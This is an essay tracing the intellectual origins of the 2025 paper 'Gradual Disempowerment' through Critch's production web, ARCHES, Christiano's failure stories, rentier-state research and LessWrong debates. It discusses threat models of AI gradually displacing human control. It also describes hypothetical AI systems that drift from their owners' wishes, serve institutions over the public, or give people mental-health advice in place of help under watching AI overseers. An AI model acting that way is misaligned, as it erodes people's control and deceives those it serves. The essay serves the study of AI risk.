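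Critch's production web does not depend on an accident. Automated companies prefer to deal with one another because people slow them down, and competition rewards the companies that do so. This mechanism is the main improvement on Alexander's story, and anyone who used it in 2025 probably got it from Critch or worked it out independently.

Before ARCHES, the scenario had appeared in Alexander's blog post and in a 2018 research article by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, which included it in a formal classification of AI risks and described it as "created by market forces". ARCHES does not list Alexander in its references. Critch cites both sources in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, so he knew them by March 2021, but this does not show whether he knew them when he and Krueger were writing ARCHES.

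Critch's list also includes Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's work on "structural risk", which concerns dangers that arise from the situation people are in rather than from one person's mistake or malice. That work traces back to Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), on systems whose parts are so tightly connected that a small fault can spread quickly. These works could have contributed to the 2025 paper's fifth claim, that failures in one part of society can make failures in another worse. Dafoe gave editorial feedback on ARCHES, so his work with Zwetsloot also comes from the circle in which ARCHES was written.

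Alexander's battery company also comes close to the 2025 paper's idea of implicit alignment. The company serves human purposes partly because it is full of people with their own reasons to take part, and those purposes disappear as the people do. Alexander described this seven years before Critch and Russell wrote that companies in a closed web would lose their incentive to protect people. In the 2025 account, people also have bargaining power because the company can't run without them. Alexander's post lacks this leverage, but it supplies a good part of the second and third claims for the economy.

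Alexander thought that automating companies would turn the political problem of regulating them into the scientific problem of making AI friendly, which he considered worse. If somebody solved the scientific problem, he would presumably worry much less, but Kulveit and colleagues would still worry.

Alexander did not expect his own scenario to happen, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably transform the world from inside a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. A commenter named Graeme objected that machines might replace workers, managers and investors but could hardly replace billions of consumers. Even if most people became economically useless, the few who owned the first AI systems would still have money and wants. The production web and the 2025 paper both need an explanation of why those owners would lose control too.

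### Kulveit's earlier work

In December 2018, eighteen months before ARCHES, Kulveit published an essay called "Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment". He treated the human mind as a collection of parts with different aims, and asked what it means to align a machine with such a mind. His doubts about the usual picture of one human and one machine therefore can't have started with ARCHES.

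Kulveit returned to the problem with Rose Hadshar in *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), which describes alignment as a relation $f$ between an AI system $A$ and another system $H$, whose wishes $A$ should serve. $H$ is *self-aligned* if $f(H,H)$ holds, that is, if $H$ stands in the same relation to itself as a well-aligned AI would to $H$. They think that most definitions of alignment either leave it unclear whether humans are self-aligned or make it clear that they aren't.

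A town council that votes five to four for a new road is a simple example. (It is not from the post.) A machine that does "what the council wants" could mean any of three things:

- It builds the road, because that is the result of the council's way of combining its members' views.
- It does what each member wants, which is impossible, since four of them don't want a road.
- It looks for a compromise that nobody could improve for one member without making it worse for another.

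Kulveit and Hadshar posted this on 14 April 2023, about two months before Critch and Russell's taxonomy and four months before the conversations Kulveit remembers having about gradual disempowerment began. Their point that alignment is a relation whose meaning depends on both sides fits well with the 2025 paper's first claim, that economies and governments can be more or less aligned with people. Someone who already thought of alignment this way could naturally apply the word to institutions.

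In February 2023 the pair had published "Cyborg Periods", which divides the history of a task into three periods, when humans do it best, when humans working with AI do it best, and when AI alone does it best. Chess has gone through all three. Different tasks move between periods at different times, so there will be many transitions rather than one. The 2025 paper needs something like this for its third claim, because it describes people losing influence as machines take over one kind of work after another. ARCHES also describes machines gradually replacing workers, but it doesn't describe the stages.

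Kulveit's "Hierarchical Agency", from November 2024, is about agents that consist of smaller agents, such as a company made of employees or a state made of ministries. He argued that game theory describes how agents on the same level interact much better than it describes how a whole interacts with its parts. The essay came out only two months before "Gradual Disempowerment", so it is better evidence of what he was thinking about at the time than of the paper's origins.

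These writings suggest how Kulveit could have reached the paper's central idea without ARCHES. If a company is an agent made partly of people, automation changes what it is made of, and the company has less need to keep its human parts satisfied. Kulveit's earlier essays discuss conflict between a whole and its parts but not a whole that can do without some of them, so he would have had to take that last step himself. Only the 2018 essay is old enough to rule out influence from ARCHES. By 2023 Kulveit could easily have read Critch, and their similar doubts about single machines and single users would have given them good reason to read each other.

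### What the social sciences offered

Economists had already worked out how machines might make human labour worthless. "Gradual Disempowerment" says it generalises the work of Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed in 2018 that new technology can in principle make everyone better off if governments can redistribute the gains cheaply enough. If they can't, workers may lose. The most extreme part of Korinek and Stiglitz's paper revives Thomas Malthus's fear of a population outgrowing its resources, with machines as the growing population. Machines also need energy and land, and their demand could raise prices until a worker's wage no longer covered the cost of staying alive.

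Korinek and Stiglitz's analysis could have supplied the economic version of claims three and six, including a route from lower wages to starvation. It appeared two years before ARCHES and doesn't need autonomous corporations or a closed web of trade. It is less helpful for claim two, because it treats the government mainly as a way to compensate workers who lose income to competition from machines. Kulveit and colleagues ask why the government would keep compensating them.

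Political history is the obvious source for that question. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers built up their states largely to fight wars. They had to get the money and soldiers from their subjects, and subjects who could resist were able to demand something in return. Some of the rights that people now have against their governments began as concessions made in return for taxes and military service.

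Research on oil-rich states provides a partial test of this idea. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were associated with less democracy. Two of his three explanations, low taxes and well-funded security forces, are close to the 2025 paper's account of rentier states. The third is that oil can make a country rich without moving its people into the kinds of work and education that help them organise.

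Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the result in 2011. They followed countries over much longer periods, including the years before they relied on oil, and did not find that greater reliance made them less democratic. Weak institutions may have led countries to depend on oil, rather than oil weakening their institutions. The disagreement affects how credible the 2025 paper is, but not where its argument came from, because "Gradual Disempowerment" could draw on the political scientists' claim whether or not it was correct.

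Tilly and this research together supply the second claim as it applies to governments, which is missing from ARCHES and from Critch's production web stories. No other part of the 2025 paper has a clearer source outside writing on AI risk. Tracing the claim through Krueger would require evidence that he had been discussing it separately from ARCHES.

The source for culture is more recent. In "Machine Culture" (2023), Levin Brinkmann and colleagues argued that intelligent machines are changing the three processes by which culture evolves. Machines add *variation* by producing new ideas, such as the moves that human Go players copied from the program AlphaGo. They change *transmission* because people now learn from chatbots as well as from one another. They change *selection* because recommendation software affects which videos and songs people see. The authors included specialists in cultural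 evolution, a field much older than today's AI systems.

If machines can generate, pass on and choose ideas, culture could in principle evolve with very little human involvement. Brinkmann and colleagues provide most of the argument for this, but they treat machine culture as something to study, with benefits as well as dangers. Kulveit and colleagues added the claim that culture is safe for people because it has depended on living human carriers, which gives their account of culture the same form as their accounts of the economy and the state.

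A common source therefore explains some parts of the 2025 paper better than others. The closed machine economy in both ARCHES and the 2025 paper could come from Alexander. But ARCHES has no similar passages on governments and culture that would need a common source, and the 2025 paper most likely drew directly on the social sciences for those parts.

### Did other people get there alone?

If several people reached the same conclusion independently of ARCHES, it is more plausible that "Gradual Disempowerment" did too. Anyone who wrote before June 2020 counts as independent. Bostrom, Alexander, and Korinek and Stiglitz each reached a different part of the 2025 argument without ARCHES. Later writers have to be judged case by case, and shared publications, colleagues or vocabulary make them weaker evidence.

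Dominic Leggett presented "Feeding the Beast" at a conference on AI and ethics in May 2021. He argued that the dangerous superintelligent machine that philosophers warn about may already exist as corporate capitalism. Leggett had probably finished his paper before Critch posted his essay on RAAPs, which appeared less than two months before the conference, but he could have seen ARCHES, which had been public for almost a year. Like the 2025 paper, "Feeding the Beast" treats a social system as the source of danger. The two differ over what AI changes, because Leggett considers the system already a threat while it still employs billions of people. His paper is evidence that a critique of capitalism could lead someone to distrust whole institutions, but not that others independently found the idea of implicit alignment.

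Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is a much weaker case for independence. In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), he argued that companies and armies will keep choosing the AI systems that help them win, and that over many rounds of copying and selection, the systems that spread will tend to be those good at gaining influence, whether or not they are good for people. This is close to the third and fourth claims of the 2025 paper, and Bostrom's evolutionary whimper is an obvious ancestor. But Hendrycks had trained at Berkeley, where Critch worked, and his 2022 list of speculative hazards with Mantas Mazeika includes "enfeeblement", the name ARCHES had given one of its risks. The word is less unusual than "prepotence", and he could have chosen it himself. Given the Berkeley connection as well, his agreement with Critch adds little independent support.

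The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh started from everyday harms. Her January 2024 paper distinguishes *decisive* AI risks, where a single overwhelming event causes catastrophe, from *accumulative* ones. In her main example, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, distrust, economic disruption and lost rights slowly weaken society until a shock it could once have survived brings it down. She shares the 2025 paper's interest in gradual change and in problems that make one another worse, so she could have supplied something like its fifth claim. But institutions in her account fail because they have become fragile, while those in the 2025 paper may work very well for someone other than the public. She was also writing directly about the existential risk debate, seven months after Critch and Russell published their taxonomy, so it is hard to assume she knew nothing of that discussion.

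The closest parallel is "The Intelligence Curse" by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. They compare income from advanced AI to income from oil, much as the 2025 paper does, and apply the comparison to companies as well as governments. This is the second claim of the 2025 paper, and it does not depend on a closed economy of machines.

Drago and Laine published the full series in April 2025, three months after "Gradual Disempowerment", so the series can't show that they reached the idea independently. But both had posted parts of the argument earlier. Laine wrote in late December 2024 that AI able to replace labour would make capital more powerful and give states less reason to care about their citizens. Drago posted the first version of "The Intelligence Curse" in early January 2025, more than three weeks before the paper appeared. Neither could have taken the idea from the published paper, and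 "Gradual Disempowerment" grew out of discussions that began in 2023, before either post.

Each group may still have heard the other's argument in conversation, since both wrote for LessWrong and Kulveit had been describing his to people for well over a year. Drago and Laine might also have read Critch, but that would not explain the likeness, because the comparison with oil states appears in neither ARCHES nor Critch's stories. The simplest explanation is that both groups knew the research on oil and applied it to AI around the time replacing most human labour began to look feasible.

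This is good evidence that people could reach the paper's argument about the state without ARCHES. It is much weaker evidence for the economic argument, because ARCHES contains something similar and most of the later writers had some way of knowing about it. The list of parallels is also biased, since anyone looking for precursors will notice the few authors who agree with the 2025 paper and overlook the many who thought about automation and reached other conclusions.

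## How readers have connected the texts

Readers of "Gradual Disempowerment" began naming precursors soon after it appeared. One reader responded by linking to two 2021 comments by other people on Critch's essay about robust agent-agnostic processes (RAAPs). If those comments also count against the paper, then the essay and the paper share an argument, whether or not one came from the other.

### The objection to Critch's essay

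Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who studies AI alignment, objected that the machines in Critch's production web were misaligned in the ordinary sense, because the management software did not pursue the goals of the companies' owners. She therefore saw no need for a new kind of research. Critch asked which decision in the story showed this, since a bad ending does not prove that any one machine failed its owner. Kosoy granted that AI systems with different owners could do damage together, like boats that overfish the same sea. But she suggested that people could ask aligned AI to design more cooperative AI, and that the systems would have reason to become cooperative if they thought others might. Aligning each system with its user could then be enough, though she thought the question needed more research.

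Christiano asked at what point a firm aligned with its shareholders would use its resources against them. He agreed that such a firm would automate fully, trade with other automated firms and reinvest most of its earnings. But the reinvested money would still belong to the shareholders, who could decide later what to do with it. If farmland and oxygen ran short, he would expect aligned firms to work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for their factories. Nobody in Critch's story does this, and Christiano was mainly puzzled by why the shareholders fared so badly.

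Critch replied that boards would already have told their software to consult them less often, which led to a disagreement about the word "aligned". Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree. He warned against rounding numbers close to 1 up to 1, since tiny risks add up over a million operations, as in his 2020 calculation. In his story, each board accepts slightly worse alignment in return for speed. Christiano replied that software is a central example of misalignment if it keeps a board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. Christiano's definition therefore made Critch's companies misaligned, even though they could begin highly aligned and get gradually worse in Critch's sense of the word.

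They also disagreed about how much a firm loses by looking after people. Christiano imagined a world where the average person saves 99% of their income and one person saves only 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, that person's share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the share is multiplied by

$$10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99-1}\approx 0.69$$

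so it falls by less than a third, which makes his point stronger. Critch was more worried about the early years, when he thought ruthless firms might gain a larger advantage.

Critch gave the example of two rival cultures, A and B, which both want to preserve human values. A group within A starts to put efficiency first. The change is too subtle to alarm the leaders of either culture, but it makes A productive enough to threaten B, so B lets a similar group grow. In time the two groups cooperate well enough to overwhelm both cultures. Christiano did not see why they would cooperate. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese one would do worse than one that sold them.

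Carl Shulman argued that a handful of powerful states can overrule any company, and that honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that everyone, including the leaders, was about to die. He thought this would give the leaders the kind of motive that has kept them from fighting a nuclear war. Critch saw at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would race each other into human extinction this century by giving up control of their technology. Shulman admitted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't.

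Rohin Shah made the most useful comment while summarising the essay for a newsletter. He thought that Critch's story and Christiano's 2021 story each depended on failures of both alignment and coordination, and that neither story would be very plausible if people largely fixed one of these failures. Critch agreed. In doing so he conceded much of Christiano's point about the production web, because it means that good enough alignment would prevent it. The remaining dispute was over how good alignment was likely to get, and whether an extra researcher would do more good by working on alignment or on cooperation.

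### The same objection in 2025

In the LessWrong discussion of "Gradual Disempowerment", a commenter addressed as Ryan, apparently the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubted that the paper's scenario could happen if developers were able to align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. He said that Kosoy and Christiano had already argued this in response to "a post making a similar claim". That post was almost certainly Critch's RAAP essay, where both raised the objection. Steven Byrnes, who discussed the same links, described Christiano's comment as being about aligned chief executives who would see the danger and coordinate to avoid it.

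One of the paper's authors thanked Greenblatt for the pointers, called the objection a good one, and said that the answer depended on how hard it is to coordinate. If it is hard, people may walk into the trap "with eyes wide open". Kulveit, another author, did not accept that the old replies applied. He said he was confused about why Kosoy's response to "something slightly different" had much relevance, and asked Greenblatt to state his disagreement in the paper's own terms. Greenblatt still thought Kosoy's response was directly relevant, but didn't think the point was worth settling.

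Kulveit's reason was that organisations rather than individuals develop and deploy most AI. He thinks organisations try to preserve themselves and are much less aligned with people than they seem. To take an invented example, a ministry's AI could serve the ministry faithfully by protecting its budget while becoming steadily less useful to the public and even to the minister.

Greenblatt doubted that powerful people would allow this. He expected directors, shareholders and politicians to ask AI advisers whether a new arrangement would take away their power, and to reject it if so. Each could do this out of self-interest, without needing to cooperate. Kulveit thought Greenblatt overestimated how much control such people have even now. In his view, a prime minister or chief executive gets power, money and status in exchange for serving the institution, which he called "the local god". He also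 imagined an AI adviser that admits people are losing power and need to reform their government. It can't help them do so because AI overseers aligned with the government are watching it, so it offers them mental health advice instead.

Kulveit was right that his argument differs from the production web, but the old replies are more relevant than he allowed. In 2021 Christiano considered the possibility that each AI system in a firm was aligned while the firm as a whole was not, and complained that Critch had said little about how or why that would happen. The 2025 paper's account of institutions can be read as an attempt to explain this, whether or not its authors had seen Christiano's complaint.

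Byrnes was torn, and he gave a different reason to doubt that good advice would be enough. He suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI system that satisfies people's preferences will not make unwise people wise. Someone may want to live well in ten years but also want to avoid questioning a cherished belief today. If the AI respects the second wish, the person may end up miserable even though the AI obeyed. A race will also continue if half of all decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to slow it but the other half refuse.

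In a later LessWrong discussion, a critic argued that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment rely on either misaligned AI or a few people gaining too much power. Kulveit replied that they need neither if "aligned" means roughly that an AI system does what its developer wants and approves of. He agreed that alignment would prevent the problem if it means that the system does what humanity would want after ideal reflection. Another reader then asked whether the machines in Christiano's two stories were substantially less aligned than Kulveit's first definition required. If they weren't, much of the contrast between Christiano and the 2025 paper would come from their different uses of "aligned".

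In the same discussion, Kulveit used the British monarchy to show how formal authority can survive without real power. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say over the money. A reader objected that kings lost their power through rebellions and executions, which look much more like a violent takeover than a gradual decline. The same reader thought persuasive writers also played a part, though a smaller one, and that AI systems might persuade people to hand over power in the same way.

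### The two-team model

A defender of the paper, apparently David Krueger, gave Greenblatt a simple model of why aligned AI might not keep people in charge. Two teams of people and AI systems, A and B, compete. People run both teams at first, then decide whether to stay in charge for the next week. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The team that is more powerful at the end of the week survives. The defender predicted that Team A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

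Each AI system in the model does what its team asked, so the model seems to provide what Christiano had wanted from Critch, a case in which aligned AI leaves people without power. Its result depends heavily on the rule about who survives, as some invented figures show. Suppose that the teams start out equally powerful, and that A's power grows by 10% a week and B's by 8%. After $n$ weeks, B's share of their combined power is

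$$\frac{1.08^{n}}{1.08^{n}+1.10^{n}}$$

B's share of the two teams' combined strength is about 45% after 10 weeks and 14% after 100. By then B is more than 2,000 times as strong as it was at the start, and its people are still in charge. But if only the stronger team survives each week, A eliminates B at the end of the first week, when A's strength is 1.10 and B's is 1.08.

It also matters whether B keeps paying for human control or pays only once. The next table compares three survival rules using the same invented growth rates.

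| Survival rule | B grows by 8% every week | B grows by 8% in the first week, then by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the stronger team survives each week | B is gone after week 1 | B is gone after week 1 |
| A team is eliminated once its rival is twice as strong | B is gone after week 38 | B survives with 49.5% |
| Both teams always survive | B's share falls towards zero, but its power grows | B keeps 49.5% |

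Greenblatt questioned both assumptions. He asked why both teams could not survive, and he thought keeping people in charge would set B back once rather than continually. If alignment is solved, he argued, B can tell its AI to make its people as powerful as possible. The AI can then seek power in all the ways A's can, and let the people decide later how to use it. B must keep its people alive in the meantime, but Greenblatt estimated that feeding all of humanity now costs only about 1% of the world economy.

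He then gave his own version, in which A and B are AI companies and only one of them wins. B starts with a random lead or lag of up to three months. If alignment is solved, B has almost a 50% chance of winning. If it isn't, B might spend a month on safety work that has a 50% chance of success. B then wins the race only if it began more than a month ahead, so its chance of both winning and keeping control is

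$$\frac{2}{6}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{6}$$

This is three times worse than an even chance. But Greenblatt attributed the loss to a failure to align AI combined with rivals who didn't care about staying in control, and he did not think the 2025 paper described such a case.

Another commenter thought that competition would still ruin companies that kept human workers. For $10,000 a month, one company could employ a person and five AI workers while a rival employed ten AI workers, and investors would prefer the rival. Greenblatt did not deny that everyone might soon be out of work, but claimed that some people would keep control of the companies and could cheaply support everyone else. The commenter feared that this would leave one to three people with power over the world. So even if Greenblatt is right, most people might still lose their influence, as "Gradual Disempowerment" warns, but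 to other people rather than to machines.

The rule that only the stronger team survives fits a war better than a market, where the second-best firm often lasts for decades. The two-team model therefore shows that aligned AI may not save people who face ruthless and immediate elimination, but it doesn't show that they will face it. Even without elimination, a recurring cost would shrink B's share every year, as happened to Bostrom's hobbyists, and B's people would suffer what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

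### A successor, a relative or a new class

Readers have placed the 2025 paper in several traditions. A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum treated it as a successor to Christiano's *What failure looks like*. According to the essay, Christiano describes how humanity might go out with a whimper, and Kulveit and colleagues expand on his prediction by explaining the incentives and feedback loops that could bring it about. The essayist, who described themselves as fairly new to AI safety, was working back from recent publications. That may be why the essay starts with Christiano, whom the 2025 paper cites and whose own essay is among the best-known texts on the subject.

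Greenblatt put the paper closer to Critch in his comment, where he used replies to Critch as replies to the paper. He also thought the difference between the paper's story and Christiano's slow one was important. But he said only that Critch's essay made a similar claim, and did not suggest that the paper's argument came from it. He admitted that he had not read the paper in detail.

Writers also sometimes treat gradual loss of control as a standard type of risk, without tracing the idea's origins. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists it as one of six catastrophic risks, alongside sudden loss of control. Chin includes it partly because it combines features that the other risks do not, and partly because people increasingly find it credible. Chin also describes a taxonomy of six risks that begins with "diffusion of responsibility"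 and is recognisably Critch and Russell's, but only as one of more than a dozen earlier overviews.

By contrast, the philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), places gradual disempowerment in "a new class" of scenarios that have recently emerged as an alternative to stories of sudden takeover. He includes scenarios from Kulveit and colleagues, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Joshua Krook, and Ishizaki and Sugiyama. He cites Bostrom, Yudkowsky and other writers on sudden catastrophe, but not Christiano, Critch or ARCHES. The class therefore looks new compared with takeover stories, but he does not compare it with the earlier writing on slow loss of control.

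The members of the class differ somewhat. Krook expects people to lose their autonomy slowly until AI systems run society, which is close to the 2025 paper. Ishizaki and Sugiyama model AI systems that improve themselves until they reach a technological singularity, which is more like the older stories. Jedlička groups them because they all assume that technology will advance without serious interruption. The grouping is reasonable for a critique, but it is little evidence of where any of the authors got their ideas.

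Jedlička's main complaint is that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes the danger worse and ignores feedback that might reduce it. People interpret what is happening to them, and they organise and resist. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and the expectation of powerful AI could likewise set off a political upheaval before the AI exists. He allows that events might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before a revolution interrupts them. He is a little unfair to the 2025 paper, which discusses resistance and gives reasons why it might fail, but he is right that conflict has a small part in its account. The two-team model has the same gap, since neither team has to deal with strikers, voters or courts.

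A reader had made a similar complaint about Critch's essay in 2021. He told everyone he mentored on alignment to study it, but thought it exaggerated how efficiently markets work. He argued that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against those that automate. The RAAP essay and the 2025 paper attracted the same two objections, that aligned AI would warn its owners and that real societies would push back.

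### What a likeness can show

This repeated objection is weak evidence that "Gradual Disempowerment" descends from the earlier writing. Anyone who argues that many obedient machines could together ruin their owners will be told that an obedient machine would warn its owner. Critics would probably raise this objection whether "Gradual Disempowerment" borrowed the argument or reached it independently.

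The replies resemble each other too. The two-team model is close to Critch's story of two cultures, and both use the letters A and B, though those are common labels. If Krueger wrote the model, he was defending the new paper with reasoning very like that of Critch, his co-author on ARCHES. But he offered it after the paper had appeared, in a discussion that began with links to the old debate. He could have remembered Critch's example, read it that week, or thought of the model on the spot. The mechanisms also differ, because Critch's culture B imitates its rival, while team B refuses to and is eliminated.

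Readers also tend to notice similarities to works they have already read. People who discussed the 2025 paper on LessWrong compared it with Christiano's slow story, Critch's essay, Dan Hendrycks's arguments about natural selection, a post called "The benevolence of the butcher", and an essay by Byrnes on defending the world against out-of-control AI. The paper is unlikely to descend from all five. Each comparison is evidence that the reader knew the older work, but not that Kulveit and colleagues did.

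Critch's essay shows that a strong likeness can be misleading. In 2021, a reader said that the production web, especially its self-copying factories, reminded him of "Autofac", a 1955 story by Philip K. Dick. Critch agreed that the resemblance was strong, but he had not read the story. He then added a reference to it. Without the comments, a historian might conclude from the resemblance and the reference that Critch had taken the factories from Dick.

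Critch also added Katja Grace's essay "Misalignment and Misuse" to his list of earlier successes in thinking about such processes after a reader mentioned it. At least one work therefore joined that list because a reader noticed the likeness after he had published. Other readers pointed to Kaj Sotala's 2018 account of control passing slowly to AI systems that trade with one another, and to the work of the AI theorist Eric Drexler, which one of them thought already contained the main insight of Critch's essay.

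Jedlička's description of the scenarios in "Gradual Disempowerment" as new is weak evidence against descent from earlier writing, because readers can miss real connections. Critch and Russell's paper, for example, owes a great deal to ARCHES, but a reader could not tell this from its references. The evidence is weaker still because "Gradual Disempowerment" cites Christiano, Critch and ARCHES.
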